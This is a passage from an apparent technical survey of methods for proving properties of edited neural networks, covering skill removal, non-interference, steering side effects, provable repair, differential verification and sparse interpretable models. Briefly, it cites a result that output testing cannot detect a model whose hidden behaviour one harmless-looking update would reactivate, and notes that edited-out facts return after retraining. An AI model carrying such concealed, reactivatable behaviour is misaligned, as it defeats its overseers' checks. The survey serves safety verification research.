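|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, separate skills | Exact solver | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
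| Two inputs, entangled skills | Exact solver | At least 0.6 | 0.0961 (0.0961) |
| Three inputs, two hidden layers | Exact solver | At least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Threshold-gate transformer | Exact solver with blended tokens | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
| Modular-addition transformer | Exact solver | At least 0.05 | At least 0.002 |
| Softmax transformer | CROWN | At least 0.0091 | At least 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

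In the softmax transformer, the researchers blocked attention at particular positions in the text instead of ablating a circuit, because the greedy search found no set of heads and neurons that it could remove without harming skill B. Skill A fell to chance accuracy, while skill B stayed at 100%. The proof shows that cutting this route removes skill A, but not that anyone has found the skill's mechanism. Because the edit is tied to positions, it would also be hard to use on ordinary text, where the relevant words can appear anywhere.

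Uddin and colleagues' proofs for the two exact transformers cover every text those models can take as input, but their proof for the softmax transformer covers only noise around embeddings.

### Whether the output still depends on the forbidden input

A skill can be absent by the definition above while the output still carries information about the input that the skill used. Suppose the output for skill A is −12 when the forbidden input is low and −2 when it is high. The skill counts as absent because both values are negative. But anyone who sees the output can still tell whether the input was low or high, and adding 5 to the output would restore the skill.

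To rule this out, Uddin and colleagues test for non-interference, a property from computer security. It requires the output to stay the same when only the forbidden input changes. They measure departures from it with the certified influence,

$$\max_{x,\,x'} \left|\,g_A(x) - g_A(x')\,\right|,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ lie in the same region and differ only in the forbidden input. To calculate it, they put two copies of the edited network into one solver query and search for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than some limit $\kappa$. Bisection then finds the smallest $\kappa$ for which no such pair exists. Software engineers call this method self-composition, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes how it applies to neural networks.

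In the two-input network with separate skills, the edit reduced the influence from 22 to less than 0.001. In the network with entangled skills, the edit reduced it only from 63 to 10. This second edit had looked perfect by the other measures, since the solver had proved removal up to the limit of the search and skill B's radius had not changed.

In the threshold-gate transformer, the influence was exactly 0, so the output for skill A does not depend on the quotation marks. This held at higher noise levels than removal did, because both copies of the network receive the same noise, which can push both outputs above zero without creating any difference between them. Neither claim implies the other, so an editor needs to prove both. For example, an output that was always positive would pass the influence test but fail removal.

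Zero influence also applies to only one output. The model may still hold the forbidden information internally and use it for other outputs. Retraining may also reconnect the information, as happened when Guo and colleagues retrained models on some of the athletes' sports.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking exact non-interference in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as is checking whether two networks are equivalent. In the worst case, both are as hard as ordinary verification. Wurm also argues that exact non-interference is too strict for trained models. If the forbidden input correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually depend on it slightly, often by too little to matter.

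Wurm suggests a more useful alternative, comparing the sets of outputs that two groups of inputs can produce, but this appears to be harder. Wurm leaves open whether some useful property lies between the two and is no harder to check than ordinary verification. Certified influence with a limit $\kappa$ above zero seems to be such a property. It requires only that every pair of matching inputs give outputs within $\kappa$ of each other, and Wurm's general result places claims of this form in co-NP.

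### Why steering disturbs other skills

Uddin and colleagues also compared types of edit. In a network with one hidden layer, the output for skill B is a weighted sum of neurons:

$$g_B(x) = b + \sum_j W_{B,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j(x)),$$

where $z_j$ is the input to neuron $j$. If skill B gives a neuron zero weight, ablating that neuron cannot change $g_B$ on any input.

Steering with a vector $v$ at dose $s$ adds $s v_j$ to each $z_j$. Every neuron that was active and stays active changes its output by exactly $s v_j$, and every neuron that stays inactive contributes nothing. The output for skill B therefore shifts by

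$$s \sum_{j \text{ active}} W_{B,j}\,v_j,$$

which is proportional to the dose until the first neuron switches on or off. Suppose $g_B$ is 1 on some input and two active neurons have weights 2 and 1. If the steering vector's entries for them are −0.1 and 0.05, each unit of dose lowers $g_B$ by 0.15. As long as no neuron switches, skill B survives a dose of 4, which leaves $g_B$ at 0.4, but fails at a dose of 7.

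A steering vector is usually a difference between average activations, so it has nonzero entries for many neurons, including some that other skills use. In the network with separate skills, applying such a vector at a dose of 4 reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908, and a dose of 16 reduced it to 0.0656. At high enough doses, the solver refuted the claim that skill B was preserved. In the threshold-gate transformer, no dose both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

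Uddin and colleagues' results depend more on which neurons an edit touches than on the contrast they draw between surgical edits and steering. When they steered only skill A's neurons, skill B's radius did not change. At a large enough dose, this kind of steering is identical to ablation. Ablation also caused damage when the skills shared components, as the lower radii for the three-input network and the threshold-gate transformer show. Li and Subramani found that language models share components widely between tasks, so ablating a circuit in a language model will rarely leave every other skill unaffected.

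Nor is a higher dose always a safer way to remove a skill. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose inputs are always 1, 2 and 3. Suppressing all of them by $s$ gives

$$g_A = -1 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-s).$$

With no steering, $g_A$ is 1 and the skill is present. At dose 1 it is −1, so the skill is gone. At dose 2 it is 1 again, because the steering has now turned off the second neuron, which was suppressing the skill. At dose 3 all the neurons are off and $g_A$ returns to −1. An engineer who has proved removal at one dose must therefore prove it again before increasing the dose.

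The same solver can check edits to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a network where skill A was split across three features, holding features at fixed values removed the skill with a preservation radius of 0.064, compared with 0.100 for ablating neurons. The formula for steering applies only to networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, later neurons transform the shift, and nobody has proved an equivalent result.

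### Choosing an edit that meets the claim

Uddin and colleagues choose an edit and then try to prove that it works. Older research starts with the claim to be proved and searches for new weights that satisfy it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does this for polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. In a network built from linear pieces, the method divides each polytope into parts on which the network is linear. If the corners of each part give acceptable outputs, so does every point between them. The method therefore repairs the network at these corners, using a modified architecture that keeps the boundaries between the parts fixed while the weights change.

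Cutting up the region becomes impractical when there are many parts. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids this step with a form of bound propagation that treats some weights as unknowns. The limits on the output then become linear constraints on the new weights, and a standard optimiser finds the smallest change that satisfies them. On 423 problems from a verification competition, the method found a provably correct edit every time, while the better of two alternatives succeeded on 185. Tao and Thakur also edited classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, by changing only the last layers.

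Before Uddin and colleagues began their work, researchers could already prove that an edited network behaves correctly throughout a region. Uddin and colleagues mainly extend such proofs to the edits used in interpretability and prove removal and preservation separately. Tao and Thakur keep the change to the weights small, but this does not guarantee that other skills survive. An engineer who wanted that guarantee would have to state in the claim to be proved that those skills survive.

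*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the second-to-last layer of a text classifier. The edit must correct a list of misclassified texts and preserve the model's answers on a second list, but it doesn't have to preserve answers on any other text. In tests, it met both requirements on every listed text. Each corrected text also gets a certified radius, based on the correct answer's lead over the alternatives and how much the last two layers can magnify a change. This radius applies to the vector that enters the edited layer, so it doesn't show which changes to the text are safe.

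Searching for an edit is harder in principle than checking one, because the search must find weights that work for every input. Tao and Thakur's method is fast because it searches only among edits it can verify with its own bounds. It may therefore miss a valid edit, but any edit it returns comes with a proof.

### How large a model the proofs can reach

Uddin and colleagues measured the exact solver's limits on unedited versions of the threshold-gate transformer. Each query covered all texts of a given length, either without noise or with noise of up to 0.005, and had a 300-second time limit.

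| Vector width | Heads | Tokens | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 seconds | 155 seconds |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 seconds | 230 seconds |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 seconds | Out of time |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 seconds | Out of time |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | Out of time | Out of time |

More computing power would not fix every failure. With vectors of 8 numbers and texts of 8 tokens, the solver finished but could not settle the claim, because the blended tokens made the region too large. For the largest model, two queries with more noise were still unfinished after 30 minutes.

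Uddin and colleagues propose bound propagation on a small pretrained language model as the next step. Results from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that CROWN alone would not work well. They tried to prove, for unedited models, that small embedding noise doesn't change which token a head attends to most. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, with noise of up to 0.001, CROWN proved this in 0.2% of cases. Attacks failed to change the token in 78.1% of cases, so most of CROWN's failures probably came from loose bounds.

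Their own method confirmed 47.9%, partly because it uses the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the weight on the first token is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Based on these ranges alone, the first two could tie at 0.5. But since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first must be the largest.

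The method also confirmed GPT-2's predicted next token for 20 of 50 inputs, with noise of up to 0.002. GPT-2 is far larger than any model in Uddin and colleagues' study. Attacks found no false certificate in 450 checks, but these results are not complete proofs. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates one source of error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

### Embedding noise and changes of wording

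A complete proof about embedding noise may not cover any change in wording. In the softmax transformer, replacing one token with its closest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified removal radius of 0.0091. The proven region around a text therefore contains no other text.

The gap is smaller in some pretrained models, but still large. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour. The median distance was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030, while the noise levels in their tests were 0.001 to 0.002. Even the closest pair of tokens was therefore at least 15 times too far apart for the proofs to cover replacing one with the other.

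*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) suggests that a certified radius can ease concerns about attacks that replace words with synonyms, but this holds only for synonyms whose embeddings fall inside the radius. At the noise levels tested, no two tokens in Uddin and colleagues' softmax transformer or in BERT-tiny have embeddings that close together.

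The attacks on the softmax transformer have the same limitation. Noise of 0.03 broke the removal claim, but every single-token change moves the embedding farther than that. The skill might therefore be absent on every real text, even though the claim fails at 0.03. A different text might also restore the skill, even though the claim holds for noise up to 0.0091.

The blended tokens solve this problem for the threshold-gate transformer because the region includes every text and the noise around it. Using the same approach on the softmax transformer would require useful bounds over a region hundreds of times wider than the one CROWN could handle.

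Another approach measures distance in the text itself. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, a method that trains text classifiers so that their outputs can change only by a limited amount for each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If each answer's score can change by at most 1 per character, each edit can reduce an answer's lead by at most 2, so an answer that leads by 5 will still lead after any two edits. LipsLev works for convolutional classifiers trained with this limit from the start. Uddin and colleagues list a similar guarantee for edited language models as future work.

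## Proofs of how far an edited model can move from the original

To prove that an edit removes a skill, an engineer needs an exact description of the skill, which may be impossible to write for real harms. Another kind of proof needs no such description, because it bounds the distance $\lVert F'(x) - F(x) \rVert$ between the outputs of the edited model $F'$ and the original model $F$, whatever those outputs mean.

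### Adding up errors layer by layer

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a theorem that limits how far an edited model's output can move from the original's, building the limit one layer at a time. (Andric calls a layer, with its attention heads and MLP, a block.) Suppose an edit replaces each layer $B_i$ with an altered version $\hat{B}_i$. The theorem uses two numbers per layer. The local error $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest possible difference between the two versions' outputs on the same input. The Lipschitz constant $L_i$ limits how much either version can increase the distance between two inputs. If the inputs are a distance $d$ apart, that version's outputs are at most $L_i d$ apart.

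Let $x_i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ be the vectors that reach layer $i$ in the original and altered models, and let $d_i$ be the distance between them. Then

$$d_{i+1} \le \lVert \hat{B}_i(\hat{x}_i) - \hat{B}_i(x_i) \rVert + \lVert \hat{B}_i(x_i) - B_i(x_i) \rVert \le L_i d_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, which this layer may stretch, and the second is the error that this layer adds. Both models start from the same input, so $d_0 = 0$. After three layers, the limit is $L_2 L_1 \varepsilon_0 + L_2 \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. If every error is 0.01 and every layer can double a difference, this comes to 0.07. For $n$ layers,

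$$\lVert \hat{F}(x) - F(x) \rVert \le \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1} L_j.$$

Andric wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The crosscoder recipe described earlier uses the same recurrence and also failed to give a useful limit for a whole model.

Andric's figures for TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small chat model with 22 layers, show how fast the limit grows. The last column below shows what each layer would contribute if the model had only these five layers.

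| Layer | Local error | Lipschitz constant | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 | $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 | $9.3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 | $8.6 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 | 0.041 |

Layer 0 has the smallest error but contributes almost all of the total, because four later layers can amplify that error. In the real model, 21 layers follow layer 0, and if their constants resemble those in the table, the limit is above $10^{100}$. The largest difference Andric observed was 2.13.

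The constants are large because each one multiplies a worst case for attention (between 100 and 570) by a worst case for the MLP (between 1,100 and 1,900). Multiplying them across layers then assumes that every layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Real layers do seem to magnify errors, but by far less than 100,000-fold. Without any magnification, the local errors would add up to at most about 0.9, if none of the 22 layers has an error above layer 20's 0.041, compared with the observed 2.13.

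### What BlockCert's certificates record

The theorem has been proved, but BlockCert's certificates contain only measurements. Andric built the system mainly to rewrite each layer of a model in a simple format that others can inspect. Each layer's certificate records how closely the rewritten layer matched the original on some prompts. It also contains hashes, which are short codes that show whether anyone has changed the files. A small program can repeat the measurements and check the hashes.

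Andric used only two prompts for the main GPT-2 small experiment and at most ten, totaling 251 tokens, for TinyLlama. A certified layer must reproduce at least 94% of its outputs to within 0.01, but its error on the rest can be larger. TinyLlama's layer 15 had one of the weakest results, 91% on a prompt that contained a cluster of safety-related phrases.

The rewritten layers use copies of the original weights, so close agreement was expected. Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between the two programs. When Andric assembled a whole TinyLlama from rewritten layers, its perplexity matched the original's 253.1618 to within 0.0001. This confirms that the new format reproduces the old computation, but it is little evidence of how well the method would handle a simplified circuit.

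Andric also acknowledges that the theorem's conditions have not been proved for TinyLlama. The theorem needs a limit on each local error for every possible input, but the errors were measured only on the listed prompts. The constants for the MLPs hold only inside a small ball of inputs. For the listed prompts, the theorem is unnecessary because running both models gives the actual distance.

### An edit that raised refusals

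Andric also used the system to document an edit that multiplies the output of TinyLlama's layer 15 MLP by a constant. Andric tried six values of the constant on 12 harmless and 12 harmful requests, and a program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusal or of harmful instructions.

| Multiplier | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
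| 0.5 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 0.33 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 0.25 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 0 | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Andric chose a multiplier of 0.33 for the reference edit. The three extra refusals are weak evidence of an effect, especially since Andric picked it using the same 24 requests. Nine harmful requests still got no proper refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, similar edits to three layers changed neither count.

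The edit changed the output of layer 15 by up to 4.26, and the difference grew to 42.23 by the end of the model. Six layers follow layer 15, so each multiplied the difference by about 1.5 on average. If each had a constant of 160,000, the smallest in the earlier table, the theorem would allow a final difference of about $7 \times 10^{31}$.

### Why a small distance cannot show removal

Even a tight limit would not show that this edit, or any other, had removed a skill. Suppose the output for a skill is 5 on some input, and the skill counts as removed at zero or below. Removal then requires the output to fall by at least 5, which an upper limit on the change cannot establish. If a proof shows that an edit moves the output by at most 8, the new output could be anywhere from −3 to 13. If the limit is 2, the new output is at least 3, which proves that the skill survived.

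Uddin and colleagues make this objection to BlockCert, and add that a small change can still damage other skills. If the output for a second skill is only 0.1, a change of 0.2 can eliminate it. A distance limit does prove that the second skill is preserved wherever its output exceeds the limit, so it is most useful for inputs that an edit should not affect.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses a distance limit to decide which weights to edit. The method multiplies selected weights by $1 + \alpha$. Averaged over a set of prompts, output $i$ of the edited layer then changes by at most

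$$|\alpha| \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\bar{n}_j,$$

where the sum runs over the selected weights and $\bar{n}_j$ is the average size of input $j$ on those prompts. The selection rule keeps this limit at least 63% lower on reference prompts than on the target prompts. But both figures are upper limits, so the actual change on the target prompts could still be the smaller one. The calculation also holds each layer's inputs fixed, although edits to earlier layers would change them. The paper accordingly presents the limit as a reason for the selection rule and not as a guarantee about behaviour.

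### Tracking the difference directly

Differential verification bounds how far the outputs of two similar networks can differ. It follows the difference between the networks from layer to layer, which gives tighter limits than bounding each network separately.

The two-neuron network from earlier, $y = h_1 - h_2$, shows the advantage. Suppose an edit changes the second neuron's output weight from −1 to −0.9. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the original output lies between −1 and 1 and the edited output between −0.9 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1.9 and 2. But the neurons have the same values in both networks, so the difference is exactly $0.1\,h_2$, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

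In a deeper network, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the inputs to matching layers, and let $W$ and $W'$ be the layers' weights. The difference after the multiplication is

$$W'(x + \Delta) - Wx = W'\Delta + (W' - W)x.$$

A ReLU can shrink or remove a difference, but it never enlarges it or reverses its sign. The difference $\Delta$ is exactly zero before the first edited layer. After a small edit, $\Delta$ starts small, and the method only needs to track how it spreads.

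In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested whether existing verifiers could prove that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy of itself. One tool could not, and another ran out of time after several hours. Their own tool, also called ReluDiff, took less than a second. It proved 745 of 842 claims about pairs of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and recognizing handwritten digits and human activity, while no other tool proved more than 413. The networks are small by current standards, with 300 hidden neurons in each collision-avoidance network.

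ReluDiff loses precision at neurons that might be on or off, because it replaces the formula for the difference with a plain range. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep a formula there by enclosing the difference between sloping planes. They also give some neurons' differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. In one example, they rounded every weight of a network with four hidden neurons to a whole number:

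| Method | Limits on the change in output |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate.

A limit on how much two networks' outputs differ does not always show whether they give the same answer. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that their differential tool, VeryDiff, gave no advantage for proving that two classifiers always agree. Near the point where a classifier switches answers, its top two answers score almost the same, so even a tiny difference between the networks can change the result. They also proved that checking such agreement is coNP-complete, as is checking exact equivalence.

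Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, that the networks agree wherever the original is confident enough. If the original gives its answer a probability of at least 90%, every other answer has at most 10%, so the top logit leads by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The answer stays the same if every logit moves by less than half that lead, about 1.1. For claims of this kind, VeryDiff settled over four times as many queries as $\alpha$-$\beta$-CROWN. For limits on the numerical difference between the outputs, it was typically more than 300 times as fast on pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider.

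*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's method to pairs of runs of a single network. Uddin and colleagues' certified influence also compares two runs of one network, so a similar method might help calculate it. That method would first need to handle attention, since ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff all work on feed-forward ReLU networks.

### Reusing an old proof

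An engineer who has a proof about the original network may be able to reuse part of the work after an edit. Complete verifiers often divide a hard claim into cases until they can prove each one, and most of the effort goes into finding a good division. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that saves the division from the original proof and tries it on the edited network.

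In the two-neuron network, simple ranges confirmed that $y \le 0.6$ once the interval had been cut at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. After the edit from −1 to −0.9, the same cuts still work for three of the four pieces. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the upper limit rises from 0.6 to $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, so the verifier needs one more cut, at 0.7, to complete the proof. It has to check every piece again because the old calculations used the old weights, but it can reuse the first three cuts instead of searching for them.

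IVAN also drops divisions that helped little the first time. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the edited network from scratch took nine bound calculations, while IVAN needed three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch across classifiers for digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on collision-avoidance networks. These savings would not be enough to make complete verification of a language model feasible. The method also requires the edited network to have the same architecture, which allows ablations and weight changes but not added components.

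### Searching for a change that meets the specification

Provable repair, introduced earlier, searches for new weights that satisfy a specification. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, study the version with a finite list $S$ of misclassified inputs. If $\theta$ holds the original weights and $F(x)$ is now the correct label for $x$, the problem is to

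$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max N_{\theta + \delta}(x) = F(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in S.$$

They keep the change small, hoping to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs, but their own example shows that a small change does not guarantee this. A toy network outputs 11 and −11, when the second output should be larger. The smallest repair to a single layer changes one weight by 2.21. A repair across two layers has a smaller total change, 2.11, but part of it lowers a weight from 0.01 to 0, which later weights amplify into a drop from 10 to 0 in one hidden neuron. On the input being repaired, both repairs move the two outputs by the same total, 22.1. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Edits to very few weights likewise caused large side effects in the language models described earlier.

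Some methods repair a whole region by checking its corners, but a box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners. Even the 48 noise dimensions of Uddin and colleagues' threshold-gate transformer would give about 280 trillion. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid checking corners by using bound propagation during training. They leave the original network in place and train a small extra network, or patch, for each region that needs repair. The training loss is the amount by which the proven limits on the output violate the specification. When it reaches zero, every input in the region provably gets the right answer.

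A separate rule identifies which region an input belongs to and adds the output of that region's patch to the output of the original network. In experiments on image classifiers, this repaired every region tested. If each patch were active only inside its own region, the network would provably behave as before everywhere else. Chi and colleagues give up this guarantee by also applying the patches to other inputs, in the hope of making the network more robust there too. Patches have another drawback for removing a dangerous skill, because the original mechanism stays in the weights and anyone who can delete the patch can restore the skill.

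### How far these methods reach with transformers

Provable repair has been applied to full-sized text classifiers, but only by editing layers near the output. Hsu and colleagues choose the new weights using a linear approximation of the network, so the optimisation alone guarantees nothing about the real model. They then confirm the result by running the repaired model on every listed text. Because they edit the second-to-last layer, their certified radius doesn't involve a long product of constants like the one for TinyLlama.

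Editing the last matrix avoids the problem of later layers. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) use this in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* to prove a claim about a very large family of edits. They replaced GPT-2's output matrix with one whose entries are all +1 or −1 times a common scale, then looked for signs they could flip, in any combination, without changing the model's top prediction on any of 23,735 contexts.

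Eamaz and Soltanalian's proof compares the top token's lead with the most that the permitted sign flips could reduce it. Suppose the top token leads a rival by 3. If the flips can lower the top token's score by at most 1.2 and raise the rival's by at most 1.5, the lead cannot fall below 0.3. Checking every rival in every context this way covers all combinations of flips at once. They found 50,623 signs that can flip freely, which gives $2^{50{,}623}$ different edits with the same predictions on a finite list of contexts. The proof doesn't cover any other text.

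Families of permitted edits were tested on two larger models, using 8,192 new texts for each. The chance that any permitted edit changes a prediction on a new text is at most about 0.26% for OLMoE-1B-7B, with 27,550 editable weights, and about 0.29% for SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874. These limits are statistical and apply to texts from the same source.

No method has yet proved a useful limit on how much an edit deep inside a pretrained language model can change the model's output across a region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff propose a way to prove such a limit without multiplying Lipschitz constants. They would give each layer a box of allowed inputs, prove a limit on the difference between the original and changed layer inside that box, and prove that the layer's outputs stay inside the next layer's box. If this works for every layer, the local proofs combine into one for the whole model. They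 designed the method for replacement networks, but the same comparison could apply to an edited layer. They can verify single layers in models as large as Llama-3.2-1B, but the boxes do not yet fit together. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box would have to be about five times as large.

### When a later change ends a certificate's validity

A proof about an edited model applies to the exact computation it describes. Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, or quantize it (store its numbers with fewer bits to save memory). Ugare and colleagues point out that even a slight change to the weights normally requires rerunning a complete verifier from scratch.

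Hashes like those in BlockCert's certificates reveal when someone has changed a weight file, but not whether the claim still holds. They can also miss important changes outside the file. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache. Developers often quantize this cache too, which slightly changes what the model computes but leaves the weight file identical. Eamaz and Soltanalian tested their 50,623 signs under five cache formats. All were still safe to flip when the cache used 8 bits per number, but only 38,783 (77%) were safe under every format. A certificate must therefore specify the cache format and the precision of the arithmetic as well as the weights.

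A proof about a model can still hold after a later change if its margin is large enough. Suppose one proof shows that the output for a removed skill is at most $-\gamma$ throughout a region, and a second shows that quantization changes this output by at most $\gamma$ there. The output then stays at or below zero, so the skill stays absent. The bound on the change helps to prove removal here because the first proof already shows that the skill is absent before quantization. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can provide the second proof for small ReLU networks.

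For the threshold-gate transformer, Uddin and colleagues proved their claims with a margin of $10^{-6}$, which is ample for rounding errors. That margin probably would not cover quantization to 8 bits, which can change a weight between −1 and 1 by about 0.004. Anyone planning to quantize the model would have to prove a larger margin first or verify the quantized version directly.

Fine-tuning is harder to account for because it can change every layer and nobody knows the new weights in advance. Uddin and colleagues cite *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which proves that testing a model's outputs cannot distinguish a robust model from one in which a single harmless-looking update would reactivate hidden behaviour. That result does not apply to a solver that reads the weights, but the solver's proof covers only the model before the update, and Guo and colleagues' retraining experiments showed how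 readily edited-out facts can return. After fine-tuning, the claim needs a new proof, although the developer may be able to reuse some of the old proof's case divisions.

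## Replacing a mechanism with one that can be checked

Proving things about ordinary transformers is hard, partly because they spread each behaviour over many components and use operations, such as LayerNorm and softmax, that exact solvers cannot handle. Some researchers therefore change the model first, either by training it so that its circuits are small or by replacing one mechanism with a rule that a solver can check.

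### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues train their weight-sparse transformers on Python code with a standard optimiser, but after each update they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls steadily during the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

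To extract a circuit, they gave every neuron and attention channel a switch and trained the switches to keep task performance high with as few parts on as possible. Parts that were off stayed at their average value. They did this for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code about equally well.

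Some of these circuits were simple enough for researchers to predict the model's mistakes from them. In one task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

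They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They could then choose an edit in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and apply it to the dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

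### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning finds a circuit that can do the task, but the full model may do the task differently. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then pruned one for a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning had probably assembled that circuit from parts that normally do other things.

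In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every example used for pruning named one male and one female character, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both characters had the same gender, so it can't have been following the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts. This produced 77 circuits that performed well enough on the pruning task, many of which followed the second rule.

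Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori set discarded parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded parts to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the adversary chooses. Hadad and colleagues have a similar purpose in requiring a circuit to work for a range of replaced activations.

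### Interpreting single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero and find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions to describe those places. For example, one weight affected predictions mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

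To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies, and measure the share $R$ of the lost performance that returns. They then restore the weight only where the description does not apply, and measure the share $R'$. The score is

$$\min(R,\ 1 - R'),$$

and a description passes at 0.75 if it applies to no more than half of the text. If restoring the weight in the described places recovers 80% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%, the score is 0.8. The table counts only weights whose descriptions scored reliably well on new text.

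| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so an editor would know which texts to check after changing the weight, but not how the change would affect the model's predictions on them.

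### The cost of sparse models

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both problems.

Limiting how many neurons are active may handicap a model less than limiting its number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at once. They estimate that a model with 8 active neurons per block needs blocks only 2.3 times as wide to predict text as well as one with 64. They also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce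 at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave its answer. However, each circuit explains only one prediction, and the model keeps standard attention, which is one of the main obstacles to exact proof.

### Sparse circuits on fresh prompts
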